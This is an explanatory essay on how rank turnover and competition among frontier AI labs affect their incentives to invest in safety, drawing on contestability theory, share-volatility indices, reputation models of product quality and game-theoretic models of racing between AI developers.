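# Rank turnover among frontier AI labs and competitive pressure on safety practices

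## Market leadership, turnover and contestability

A frontier lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the highest capability available. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) lists only four: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and, with some hesitation, Elon Musk's xAI. According to the paper, each has had a plausible claim to the world's best model within the past two or three years. The lead therefore changes often within a small group of companies that stays nearly the same. Rank turnover is economists' term for changes in the order of firms, whether by market share, usage or product performance.

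Turnover among frontier AI labs matters to more people than their investors because competition can affect the labs' safety practices. These are the steps a lab takes to reduce harm from its models, including testing them for dangerous abilities, building safeguards, protecting them from theft, publishing reports on the results, and sometimes delaying or limiting a release. All of this takes money or time. A lab that can lose its position in a few months might take more care because it fears losing customers after a failure, or less because it fears a rival will release first. It is hard to tell which effect is stronger without knowing what kind of competition the turnover reflects, a question economists have debated in other industries since at least the 1960s.

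Rankings also depend on the measure used. A lab may lead in customer spending, number of paying customers, usage, or scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions and tasks. These rankings can differ, since a lab with a popular free product can have the most users and still trail in business spending. The labs' shares of customers can also add up to well over 100 percent, because one customer can pay several labs at the same time (economists call this multihoming).

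### What makes a market contestable

*Contestable Markets* (Baumol, 1982) proposed judging a market by the firms outside it, rather than by the traditional method of counting the firms in it. Baumol developed the theory with John Panzar and Robert Willig, and the three published a book on it the same year. The theory defines a contestable market as one that firms can enter freely and leave without cost. Entry is free, even if it is expensive, when an entrant has no disadvantage in production technique or in the quality buyers perceive, and can work out whether entry pays from the prices incumbents charge before it arrives. Exit is costless when a departing firm can recover whatever it spent to enter, apart from ordinary wear. An expensive asset is therefore no obstacle if it keeps its value elsewhere, as when an airline gives up a route and flies the plane on another. The theory requires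 that there be no sunk costs, which are costs a firm cannot recover when it leaves.

If a monopolist makes something for $6 and sells it for $10, an outsider with the same costs can enter at $9.50, take the customers, collect the margin until the monopolist reacts, then sell its equipment and leave. Baumol calls this hit-and-run entry. The outsider cannot lose by it, so a monopolist who sees the threat cannot charge more than cost. Firms in a contestable market therefore earn no more than a normal return, even if there is only one of them. They also waste nothing, because a more efficient firm could enter and undercut them. Once two or more firms sell the same product, its price must equal marginal cost, an outcome economists usually associate with many small competitors.

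In contestability theory, the threat of entry is enough to constrain an incumbent, even if no one enters, so a perfectly contestable monopoly might keep the same owner for decades. Baumol presented perfect contestability as a benchmark and said that real markets rarely if ever meet it.

Critics replied that the benchmark is a poor guide to markets that are only close to perfectly contestable. Amavilah (2012), in *Baumol, Panzar, and Willig's Theory of Contestable Markets and Industry Structure*, summarises the early reactions. William Brock and Michael Spence doubted that all firms have access to the same technology, that entrants have no sunk costs, and that incumbents change their prices more slowly than outsiders can enter. Marius Schwartz and Robert Reynolds pressed the last point in 1983. To illustrate, an entrant that sinks an amount *S* and earns a margin of *m* per month for the *T*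 months before incumbents cut their prices gains *mT* − *S*. If *S* is zero, any delay makes entry worthwhile. If *S* is $10 million and *m* is $5 million, entry is profitable only if incumbents take more than two months to respond. If they respond within a week, a sunk cost of about $1.2 million is enough to keep the entrant out, and the incumbents can go back to charging $10.

Schwartz (1986), in *The Nature and Scope of Contestability Theory*, showed that incumbents can defeat hit-and-run entry by responding quickly on price, even where exit is easy. Whether they respond quickly enough is an empirical question, and Schwartz judged that the available evidence suggested they do. An entrant might sign customers to long contracts before the incumbent can react, but Schwartz found this threat unlikely to hold down a monopolist's price either. Laboratory experiments gave the theory partial support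 at best. Coursey, Isaac and colleagues (1984), in *Market Contestability in the Presence of Sunk (Entry) Costs*, ran experimental markets with sunk costs above zero and found weaker support for the strong form of the theory, with a wide variety of patterns over time.

### Frontier AI against the three conditions

Goldstein and Salib make the best case that the AI market is open to new entrants. In 2017 Google had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had the money and computers to exploit it, but OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it. Following the leaders is also cheap. OpenAI reported spending more than $100 million to train GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a much better model, V3, for just over $5 million. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that this figure excludes the research that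 made such a cheap run possible, but reply that OpenAI's figure excludes its research too. They expect the pattern to last because the cost of training a model to a given standard halves about every eight months, and because capability rises only slowly with computing power, so a modest budget buys most of the performance.

This is good evidence that firms can enter a few months behind the frontier. It is much weaker evidence that they can enter at the frontier, since Goldstein and Salib agree that having the best model, even temporarily, requires enormous spending. For customers who need the best model, a follower six months behind sells a visibly inferior product, a disadvantage that Baumol's definition rules out.

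Customers' experience with an established lab's model can add to a new lab's disadvantage. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a business that adapts one lab's model for its users and learns how that model behaves and fails. Some of this know-how is useless with any other model, so a business that switches has to learn again. The incumbent lab plans for this before the entrant appears. When learning is strong, it charges a low fee at first so that the customer builds up enough experience to stay. When learning is weaker but keeping the customer is still profitable, it keeps its fee high and discloses less of the technical information that would make a rival's model easier to adopt. Both strategies get harder when experience carries over from one model to another. The result is theoretical, and how much know-how carries over in practice is an empirical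 question. But if the know-how is even partly tied to one supplier, a new lab is at a disadvantage even when its model is equally good.

Costless exit, which a contestable market requires, looks less plausible. Stiglitz (1987) argued that spending on research and development is mostly sunk, and a training run is a pure case. A lab that leaves the market can rent out or resell its chips, though perhaps at a loss, but it cannot recover what it spent on computing for a model that others have since surpassed. Goldstein and Salib argue that the up-front cost does not shut anyone out if $1 billion of training and $5 billion of running costs bring in more than $10 billion. That is a fair reply to the claim that AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve at lower cost than two, but it does not address contestability, which depends on whether a firm that fails can get its money back.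 The falling costs that come with rapid progress help the next follower, but they also wipe out the value of what the last one spent.

The third condition, that entrants move faster than incumbents can reprice, fails most clearly. Training a frontier model takes months, but a lab can change its prices in an afternoon. Labs do cut prices steeply. Goldstein and Salib report that OpenAI's o3 model cost $10 per million input tokens (the chunks of text that models read) in January 2025, and that its more capable successor, GPT-5, cost $1.25 that August. They reasonably read this as vigorous competition. But a potential entrant also has to expect such cuts by the time its own model is ready, so today's prices are a poor guide to what it would earn.

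Frontier AI looks fiercely competitive but not contestable in Baumol's sense. Changes in rank among the leading labs are not evidence of free entry, because when Anthropic passes OpenAI, or Google passes both, all of these firms are already in the market. Four companies could trade places every quarter even if no fifth company could enter, while in a perfectly contestable market the order might never change. Evidence of free entry would have to come from firms that were recently outside the market. The examples are OpenAI and Anthropic, which both entered when the frontier cost far less to reach.

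### Measuring how much share moves

Rank turnover is a crude measure, because a change of leader can involve a great deal of business or hardly any. Hymer and Pashigian (1962), in *Turnover of firms as a measure of market behavior*, offered an alternative that later work on share volatility, meaning how much market share moves between firms in a period, still uses as a starting point. As Lima and Resende (2020), in *Market Share and Leadership Instability in Antitrust Analysis*, describe it, one takes each firm's change in share, drops the minus signs and adds up:

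*I* = Σ |*s*ᵢ(now) − *s*ᵢ(before)|

Hymer and Pashigian's index adds up the absolute changes in firms' shares between two dates. They used shares of an industry's total assets, but the index can be calculated for any kind of share. It ranges from 0, when no firm's share changes, to 200 percentage points, when new firms have replaced all the old ones. Because other firms gain every point that one firm loses, half the index is the portion of the market that changed hands.

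In a hypothetical market, firm A has a 50 percent share, B has 30 percent and C has 20 percent, and a fourth firm, D, could enter. The table shows three things that could happen next. Its concentration column gives the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares, which starts at 3,800.

| What happens | New shares (A / B / C / D) | Turnover index | Concentration | New leader? | Entry? |
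|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B swap places | 30 / 50 / 20 / 0 | 40 | 3,800 | Yes | No |
| D replaces C | 50 / 30 / 0 / 20 | 40 | 3,800 | No | Yes |
| B nearly catches A | 41 / 39 / 20 / 0 | 18 | 3,602 | No | No |

A swap of market shares among incumbents and the arrival of a new firm can produce the same index value, though only the new firm's arrival bears on free entry. Concentration stays the same in both cases, so a regulator who watched only concentration would miss that a fifth of the market had changed hands. In a market where three firms hold 34, 33 and 33 percent, the leader can lose its place with an index of just 2.

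Other measures capture what the index misses. Lima and Resende describe one by Paul Geroski and Saadet Toker, who looked at membership of the leading group and ignored the order within it. If *p* is the probability that a firm drops out of an industry's top five in a given period, it can expect to stay there for 1/*p* periods, or ten periods when *p* is 0.1. David Bartholomew's measure counts moves up and down within the top five and gives big jumps more weight, but it ignores entry. Frontier AI would score high on Bartholomew's measure and low on *p*, because the leading labs often change places but rarely drop out of the top five. John Sutton tracks the difference between the square roots of the leader's and runner-up's shares, scaled by how volatile the industry is. In the table's last row, this gap falls from 0.16 to 0.02 before scaling, a sign of strong rivalry that a list of leaders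 would not show.

### How long leaders last, and why shares move

Judging whether leaders in AI change unusually often requires a baseline, which research on market leadership long lacked. Without one, economists could disagree about whether 20 years is a long time for a typical leader to last. *Market Share Dynamics and the 'Persistence of Leadership' Debate* (Sutton, 2004) supplied a neutral case in which the gap between the top two firms follows a random walk. Each year's change is a matter of chance, and a narrower gap makes neither further narrowing nor recovery more likely. Random walks take surprisingly long to return to a given point, so even two equally able firms will often go many years without trading places. Sutton attributes this more to arithmetic than to economics.

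Sutton compared this baseline with 45 Japanese manufacturing industries between 1974 and 1999. In one run, the second-ranked firm overtook the leader within 15 years in 11 industries, against a prediction of 14.7. That shortfall could be due to chance, since the 95 percent range ran from 9.4 to 18.9, but the count fell outside the range for some other starting dates. A separate test took the 18 industries in which the top two firms had already swapped places once and split the remaining years in half. Chance alone would produce a swap in the second half in nine of them, but Sutton found five. The published article, Sutton (2007), concludes only that leaders in at least some industries last longer than chance would predict. More relevant to AI, no new entrant in the Japanese data overtook a market leader. By that standard, the rise of OpenAI and Anthropic past Google was remarkable, much more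 so than the later changes in rank within the group.

Lima and Resende report a study of Japanese manufacturing by Masatoshi Kato and Yuji Honjo, which found that leaders kept their places more often in concentrated industries and lost them more often in fast-growing, research-intensive ones. Frontier AI is concentrated, fast-growing and research-intensive, so the study gives no clear prediction for it. Caves and Porter's *Market Structure, Oligopoly, and Stability of Market Shares* (1978) also looked for the sources of stability. Ogur's *Competition and Market Share Variation* (1978), a US Federal Trade Commission working paper, cites an earlier draft of their study as finding that shares are steadier in concentrated industries and less steady where firms enter and leave.

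Ogur asked whether unstable market shares indicate competition at all. One school held that they reflect price-cutting. Another, associated with Leonard Weiss, attributed them to changes of model or style, and expected these changes to make an industry more concentrated over time. Ogur added a third possible explanation, chance. Buyers who shop around pick suppliers partly at random, so shares fluctuate even if no firm has changed its price or product. If a firm has half of a market of 100 equal customers, and each customer chooses afresh by coin toss, its share will move by about five points in a typical period. Ogur tested these explanations on the four largest firms in each of nine American industries, from beer to heavy trucks. Shares were less stable in the more concentrated industries, which fits chance better than price competition and contradicts Caves and Porter. The sample was small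 and Ogur listed several faults in the method, so the result does not show that share movements are mostly noise, but it does mean that anyone who treats them as evidence of rivalry must first rule out chance. In AI, the most natural explanation is probably Weiss's, that shares move when a company releases a new model.

### From power over price to care about safety

Competition authorities have used volatile market shares to assess competition. Lima and Resende report that Brazil's 2016 merger guidelines recommend testing whether shares are unstable and treat instability as, to some extent, a sign of rivalry. The usual statistical test checks whether a firm's share tends to return to its old level after a shock, and it needs about 60 monthly observations. ChatGPT, which opened the mass market for frontier AI models, has been available for only about 48 months, too short a period for the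 test.

In December 2013, the EU's General Court upheld the European Commission's approval of Microsoft's purchase of the internet-calling service Skype, which two competitors had challenged (*Cisco Systems and Messagenet v Commission*, case T-79/12). On the narrowest view of the market, consumer video calls on Windows computers, the merged company would have held 80 to 90 percent. The court reasoned that in a young, fast-growing sector with short innovation cycles, large shares can prove short-lived and do not necessarily indicate market power. Users paid nothing for most of these services and could switch if Microsoft tried to charge them.

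A frontier lab could use almost the same reasoning, and that reasoning might well be right on the question the court faced, which was whether a firm could raise its prices or let its product stagnate and still keep its customers. Economists developed contestability theory, turnover indices and persistence tests to answer questions of that sort, and these tools apply poorly to safety. Buyers notice a price rise on the next invoice but may not notice weaker testing for years, and theories of reputation help explain when that delay matters. There is also external harm, which is harm from an AI system to people other than its buyer, who had no choice in the purchase. If a stranger uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, for example, the lab's other customers have lost nothing and have no commercial reason to leave.

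Contestability may even make this worse. Baumol argued that a contestable market eliminates unnecessary costs, and his argument applies to any cost that buyers would rather not pay. If a lab spends 5 percent of its revenue on tests that mainly protect outsiders, an entrant that skips them can charge 5 percent less. The more contestable the market, the harder it is for a single firm to sustain this spending, unless the law or the courts impose it on every firm.

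Turnover figures also do not show why customers switch labs. If 20 percent of the market moves from lab A to lab B, the index is 40 whatever the reason. Customers may leave a lab because they have seen its quality or safety fall short (quality-sensitive switching), and the prospect of this gives the lab a reason to take care. Or they may leave because a rival has released a more capable or cheaper model (quality-blind displacement), and a lab that fears this has a reason to hurry.

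## When the threat of losing customers keeps quality high

The threat of customers leaving over poor quality can discipline a firm only if the firm has something to lose when they go. Adam Smith observed in 1776 that goldsmiths earn more than equally skilled workmen because customers trust them with precious metals, and a well-paid worker has more to lose by abusing that trust. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, quote Smith and work out how much a firm needs to have at stake. They assume that no court enforces a promise of quality, managers place no value on honesty, and buyers cannot tell a good product from a minimum-quality one until they have paid. In the customers' favour, they also assume perfect word of mouth, so a firm that cheats one buyer permanently loses all its buyers in the next period.

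Even perfect word of mouth is too weak to keep quality high when ordinary competition pushes the price down to cost. An honest firm then earns only a normal return, so it loses nothing of value when its customers leave. It makes more by selling the cheap version as the good one once and then closing. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay more than the minimal product is worth, so the good product disappears. To keep it on the market, buyers have to pay more than it costs to make, a premium that Klein and Leffler liken to "protection money". The extra profit on all future sales also has to be worth more today than the one-time gain from cheating.

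A higher price also makes cheating more profitable, since a seller who cheats collects it too. Klein and Leffler show that a large enough premium nearly always makes honesty more profitable still. The exception is a product whose output a cheating seller can suddenly increase by a huge amount. At an interest rate of 5 percent, output would have to rise by more than twenty times the honest level. Their example is money, which costs its issuer almost nothing to print.

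Reputation therefore conflicts with contestability, which rules out both the premium and sunk costs. Klein and Leffler consider sunk costs useful because they serve as collateral. When buyers pay a premium, new firms want to enter, and firms compete away the profits through spending they cannot recover, such as advertising or an expensive sign. A firm forfeits that spending if customers leave. Unrecoverable investment in production also serves as collateral, and it lowers the premium that buyers must pay. A frontier lab's training runs look like collateral too, but poor collateral, since a rival's better model can wipe out their value however careful the lab has been.

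Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, also concluded that high quality must sell at a premium above cost. An earlier version, Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, sets out the arithmetic. Let *c*ₕ be the cost of the good product, *c*ₗ the cost of the lowest quality the law allows, and *r* the interest rate per period. A seller who maintains quality earns *p* − *c*ₕ now and in every later period. One who cuts quality earns *p* − *c*ₗ once and leaves. The two plans are equally attractive when

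*p* = *c*ₕ + *r*(*c*ₕ − *c*ₗ)

If the good product costs $100 to make, the minimal one costs $60, and *r* is 10 percent, the premium is $4. This assumes that buyers discover the true quality after one period. If they take five periods, the premium rises to about $24. Shapiro also considers attributes that are hard to detect even after purchase, and gives safety features as the example. If buyers have only one chance in ten of discovering the true quality in any period, the premium rises from $4 to $40.

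A legal minimum standard helps indirectly. If the law raises the minimum from the $60 product to an $80 one, a seller gains half as much by cheating, so the premium halves. Buyers of the $100 product benefit even though it was always above the minimum, but people who wanted the $60 product can no longer buy it.

### A condition for taking care

Klein, Leffler and Shapiro say little about firms that lose their customers through no fault of their own, so this simple illustration adds that possibility. A lab earns a profit of π per period from its customers. It can save *s* by skipping some safety work for one period, but customers then have a chance *q* of noticing and leaving for good. In each period the lab also has a chance τ of losing its customers whatever the quality of its work, which is called quality-blind displacement. The discount factor δ is the value today of a dollar received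 next period, so δ = 0.95 means that dollar is worth 95 cents today.

Next period's profit is worth δ(1−τ)π today, because the lab collects it later and only if no rival has displaced it first. Writing β for δ(1−τ), the profit after that is worth β²π, then β³π, and so on. The whole stream adds up to βπ/(1−β). Cutting corners puts this stream at risk with probability *q*, so care pays if

*s* ≤ *q*βπ/(1−β)

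If *s* is 20, π is 10 and δ is 0.95, skipping the work saves the lab two periods' profit. With no displacement (τ = 0), future business from its customers is worth 190. If *q* is 0.2, cutting corners costs the lab 38 of that on average, so careful work is more profitable. If τ rises to 0.25, the future business is worth only about 25 and the expected loss falls to about 5. Cutting corners is then more profitable, even though customers are just as likely to notice as before. If customers become certain to notice, so that *q* is 1, the expected loss rises to about 25 and careful work is again more profitable.

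The table gives the expected loss for other combinations. Care pays wherever the figure is at least 20.

| Chance of displacement per period (τ) | *q* = 0.2 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 | 95 | 190 |
| 5% | 19 | 46 | 93 |
| 10% | 12 | 29 | 59 |
| 25% | 5 | 12 | 25 |

When customers notice only one lapse in five (*q* = 0.2), a displacement chance of a little over 4 percent per period is enough to make carelessness more profitable than care, compared with about 30 percent when they notice every lapse (*q* = 1). Displacement works much like a higher interest rate in Shapiro's formula. A 25 percent chance of displacement per period (τ = 0.25) raises the effective rate from about 5 percent per period to about 40 percent. At *q* = 0.2, a lab would then need a profit of about 40 per period to stay careful, up from about 5 without displacement.

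Turnover can therefore be high whether discipline is strong or weak. In the bottom row, a lab with watchful customers and a lab with inattentive ones face the same 25 percent chance of displacement, but only the first takes care. If no customers left over safety, that would not show they are indifferent to it, because a lab that finds care worthwhile never gives them a reason to leave.

The illustration leaves out several things that could change the answer. Klein and Leffler point out that a firm expecting its sales to grow needs a smaller premium, since it has more to lose. When τ is 0.25 and *q* is 0.2, profits would have to grow by about 28 percent per period to make care worthwhile again, which could happen in a young industry. Customers may also come back. The same few labs keep retaking the lead from one another, so a displaced lab may lose only some months of profit, whereas the formula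 treats the loss as permanent. However, skipping safety work may let a lab release sooner and so reduce τ itself, which gives it a reason to skip that work. Researchers examine this temptation directly in models of racing.

The threat of losing customers also depends on when firms expect the contest to end. Klein and Leffler show that if everyone knows which period is a firm's last, no price premium can sustain quality. The firm will cheat in the last period, so buyers will pay only for minimal quality then. With no future premium to protect, the firm will also cheat in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. An uncertain end date avoids this problem. A lab convinced that the contest will be over by a particular year would be closer to the known-end case than one that expects to sell models indefinitely.

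### Rivals as a threat and as a drain on profits

The condition takes *q* as given, but whether disappointed customers leave depends on what else they can buy. Hörner's *Reputation and Competition* (2002) starts from a puzzle about monopolists, which it credits to Bengt Holmström. Suppose a monopolist always works hard, but its product occasionally fails anyway. Its customers eventually become convinced that it is a good firm and blame each new failure on bad luck. Effort then earns the firm nothing more, so it slackens. Rivals solve the problem because customers can leave a firm as soon as they think it slightly worse than an alternative with a clean record, without having to decide that it is bad. In the case Hörner concentrates on, they leave after a single bad experience.

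Careful firms lose customers too. In one of Hörner's numerical examples, a careful firm has a 70 percent chance of a good outcome in each period and a careless one has 35 percent. After three periods, about 34 percent of careful firms still have customers, compared with 4 percent of careless ones. The risk of losing customers at these rates keeps firms' effort high.

Bad luck affects a careful firm much as displacement does, because either way the firm loses customers without having done anything wrong. Hörner's firms keep trying because survivors gain the customers of firms that fail and can charge more as their records lengthen. The simple condition leaves out these gains from turnover and counts only the losses. The example also shows that once products can fail by chance, *q* has to measure how much carelessness adds to the probability of losing customers, which here is 35 percentage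 points. If customers left after every failure but carelessness hardly changed how often products failed, many customers would switch but firms would have little reason to take care.

Hörner extends the model to firms whose customers have different experiences from one another. In this version, a firm may have to close for outside reasons, and the chance of this reduces the reward for effort in the same way as τ. Hörner can let that chance be arbitrarily small, but in frontier AI it may be large.

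The result also depends on easy switching. Customers in Hörner's model can leave a firm at no cost, and the basic version of the model fails if they can't. Once every surviving firm has a long clean record, one failure barely changes customers' opinions, so even a modest switching cost keeps them from leaving. Hörner adds that competition is unlikely to help when buyers are poorly informed and firms have only limited and costly control over quality. Multihoming brings AI customers closer to free switching, since a business that already pays two labs can move work between them quickly, but know-how tied to one lab's models makes switching harder.

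Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from similar materials. Firms set prices, buyers choose a firm, and the firm then decides whether to deliver high or low quality. All buyers learn the truth at the end of the period. The price needed to keep a firm honest is

*p*\* = *c*ₕ + [(1−δ)/δ] × (highest share ÷ average share) × (*c*ₕ − *c*ₗ)

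Since (1−δ)/δ is the interest rate, this is Shapiro's formula with one new term. Kranton calls the new term dispersion, and it is the ratio of the largest market share a firm might draw to its average share. A firm that averages 20 percent but sometimes gets 60 has a dispersion of 3, so the $4 premium in the earlier example becomes $12. Volatility in market share by itself raises the premium needed to sustain quality, because in its best period the firm has three times its usual number of customers to cheat but only an average future to lose. A lab is in a similar position when its new model has just brought in many users and it expects to lose most of them to the next release.

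Kranton then asks whether the premium can survive competition. Shapiro had assumed that buyers would shun a newcomer charging less than the quality-assuring price, and conceded that this belief was not fully rational. Kranton shows that the premium depends on it. A firm that cheats saves the difference in costs, $40 per unit in the example, whatever price it charges today, and the profit it expects later deters it from cheating. A firm charging $104 can therefore drop to $101 for one period and remain just as trustworthy. Rational buyers accept the offer, and if enough of them stay, the firm earns more overall. Every rival can do the same, so the premium cannot last. Without it, buyers have no reason to believe a promise of high quality.

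Price cuts eliminate the premium only if they win enough lasting market share to make up for the lost revenue and do not increase the firm's dispersion. If the new customers soon leave, cutting the price is a mistake and the premium survives. The premium can also survive if firms punish one another for price cuts, which Kranton's main result rules out.

Hörner and Kranton differ on how buyers interpret a low price. In Hörner's equilibrium, prices are already as low as they can go without making effort unprofitable, and buyers take any further cut as a sign of a bad firm, so no firm tries it. In Kranton's model, buyers consider what the firm stands to earn later and don't find a low price suspicious. Frontier AI seems closer to Kranton's case in this respect, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability has been falling so fast that buyers can attribute almost any price cut to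 lower costs. It is less clear whether price cuts win labs lasting market share, since customers who came for a low price can leave for a lower one.

Lock-in also has opposite effects in the two models. Switching costs weaken the threat of exit in Hörner's model, but in Kranton's they stabilize a firm's market share and so lower the price premium needed to keep it honest. Making it easier to change suppliers could therefore strengthen or weaken discipline, depending on whether customers mostly switch to punish failures or to chase the latest offer.

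The evidence on how competition affects quality is mixed, and Kranton describes it as sparse. Kwoka found in 1984 that advertising by American optometrists, which professional associations had typically forbidden, lowered both the price and the quality of their services. McMaster found in 1995 that quality suffered when British authorities put some health services out to competitive bidding. But Domberger and Sherr found in 1989 that competition made routine legal work in Britain cheaper and left clients more satisfied. Courts have been unsympathetic to the idea that competition harms quality. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe construction. The US Supreme Court rejected any defence based on the claim that competition itself is unreasonable.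 Kranton's model gives the engineers' argument a theoretical basis, though Kranton accepts that letting firms collude on price has its own drawbacks.

### When buyers see one attribute better than another

The optometrists may illustrate a more general problem that arises when buyers can compare prices more easily than quality. *Monopolistic Competition When Price and Quality are Imperfectly Observable* (Dranove and Satterthwaite, 1992) models buyers who shop around among sellers and observe both price and quality with some error. More accurate information about either one can make these buyers worse off. If they see prices more accurately but quality no better than before, a firm wins more customers by cutting its price than by improving its product. Price competition can then become so intense relative to quality competition that firms choose levels of quality far below the best, and buyers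 lose more from poor products than they save on price.

The same reasoning plausibly applies to any two attributes that differ in visibility. Customers can compare the capability of AI models fairly easily through public benchmarks and their own trials, but the thoroughness of a lab's safety testing is hard to judge from outside. With more accurate capability rankings, customers would move more quickly to whichever lab was ahead. In the simple condition, this raises τ and leaves *q* unchanged, so the reward for care falls. Dranove and Satterthwaite model price and quality, so this is an analogy, and how well it holds depends on which failures AI buyers notice.

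### Harm that customers never feel

All these models assume that the buyer eventually experiences the product's quality. Klein and Leffler's examples are quiet appliance motors, colourfast clothes and a car's fuel consumption. Customers do not experience external harm by using the product, so for this kind of harm *q* is close to zero. The expected loss from cutting corners is therefore also close to zero, whether the lab's position is secure or precarious. Larger profits do not discourage cutting corners either, because doing so does not put those profits at risk.

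A lab can also cut selectively. Suppose that of the 20 it could save, 8 pays for work that protects its customers and 12 for tests of whether strangers could misuse its models. With no displacement and *q* at 0.2 for failures that customers feel, the lab keeps protecting customers because a lapse would cost it 38 on average, but it has no such reason to keep testing for misuse. Customers might still leave on principle or to avoid association with a scandal, which would raise *q* for external harm above zero, but nothing in these models gives a reason to expect that. Otherwise, customers' vigilance helps outsiders only where the same work protects both groups. For example, security that guards customers' data may also make a model harder to steal, but testing whether the model would help someone build a biological weapon does little for the businesses that pay to use it.

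## Models of racing between AI developers

Racing means giving up safety effort or time to be first. A lab may lower its chance of displacement by racing, whereas the simple condition for taking care treated that chance as fixed. Models of racing rarely include customers who notice poor safety work. The harm in these models is usually a catastrophe that ruins the developers along with everyone else, so developers have some reason to be careful even when no customer is watching. The models are about how much of that incentive remains under competition.

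### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so only the winner's precautions matter. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

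Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

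*s* = μ/(*en*)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Below that limit, doubling the number of teams halves the level of safety. Safety rises with μ, because a wide spread of capability means that a team gains little by cutting corners.

The teams take more risks once they know how their capabilities compare. If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, but it cannot take full precautions, because the runner-up could then drop its own and overtake. To overtake a leader with safety level *s* and a capability margin of Δ, the runner-up has to set its safety at *s* − Δ, which is also its payoff. Letting the leader win gives it *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader sets *s* to Δ/*e*. With *e* at 1, a leader with a margin of 0.9 runs a 10 percent chance of disaster, and one with a margin of 0.1 runs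 a 90 percent chance.

The table applies their formulas to a case where μ is 2 and *e* is 1.

| Teams | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams reduce the chance of disaster if each team knows only its own capability and μ is high enough. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

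The model describes a single contest with no second try for the losers. Frontier labs can win back a lost lead, so for most releases, losing is probably much less bad for them than a disaster. In the model, this means low enmity and more caution. Enmity would approach 1, where losing is as bad as a disaster, only if the labs expected a release to settle the contest permanently.

### More firms with the same total resources

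In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each added team brings its own capability to the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models more firms sharing the same total resources. The firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of finishing first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. In the model, as the number of firms grows, they shift resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

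When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda's explanation: "Because other firms are racing." A firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival. Suppose, for illustration, that whoever builds AGI first has a 60 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 100, and otherwise wins a prize of 100. A firm with no rivals would not build AGI, because it would lose 20 on average. If the firm has three equally fast rivals that will race regardless, it loses 60 on average by staying out and 50 by racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", in which firms invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to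 lose by doing so.

A policy that gives each firm more resources always brings AGI forward. Below the critical number, it can still make the outcome safer because firms put some of the extra resources into safety, but above that number the effect on risk reverses. UChicago Harris reports that a firm can also benefit from credibly committing to move slowly, because its rivals then slow down too. Gan's three-lab model, described below, gives a less hopeful result on this point.

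### Releasing early or waiting to learn

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) starts with two firms that have already built their models and must decide when to release them. A firm can release its model in the first of two periods, which reveals whether the model is safe, or test it privately and decide in the second. A safe model earns a monopolist a profit of 1 per period. An unsafe one costs the firm *L* in liability, after which the firm can withdraw it. If both firms release at the same time, they split the market, and each takes half the profit or loss. A firm that releases a safe model first keeps more than half of the market when its rival follows.

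Suppose that private testing always detects danger, so a firm learns nothing extra by releasing early. Let each model have a 55 percent chance of being unsafe, let *L* be 1, and count both periods equally. A firm that releases an untested model then loses 0.10 on average in the first period, and the two firms would jointly do best to wait. Suppose also that the models share much of their design, so that both turn out safe 40 percent of the time. If the first firm to release keeps 80 percent of the market, 30 points more than an even split, going first brings it 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 in the second period. This exceeds the first-period loss of 0.10, so each firm releases early whatever the other does.

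If the first firm would keep only 60 percent of the market, the gain is 0.04 and both firms wait. At 70 percent the gain is 0.08, and the firms may both wait or both release. A firm that expects its rival to wait will also wait, since the gain of 0.08 is less than the loss of 0.10. If it expects its rival to release, it will release too, because it then bears only half the first-period loss, or 0.05. Choi and colleagues describe this as a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out.

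Early release is more tempting when the two models are similar. If the two models' risks were independent, both would be safe only about 20 percent of the time, and the gain from keeping 80 percent of the market would fall from 0.12 to 0.06. Frontier labs build their models in much the same way, so 0.12 may be closer to their situation.

When private tests miss a lot, similarity can have the opposite effect. A rival's release is the best available test of a firm's own model, so each firm would rather let the other go first, and they may wait longer than would maximize their joint profit. Choi and colleagues find that, for a given first-mover advantage, the market moves from premature release to excessive waiting as the probability of danger rises. At still higher probabilities, the firms would wait even if they coordinated.

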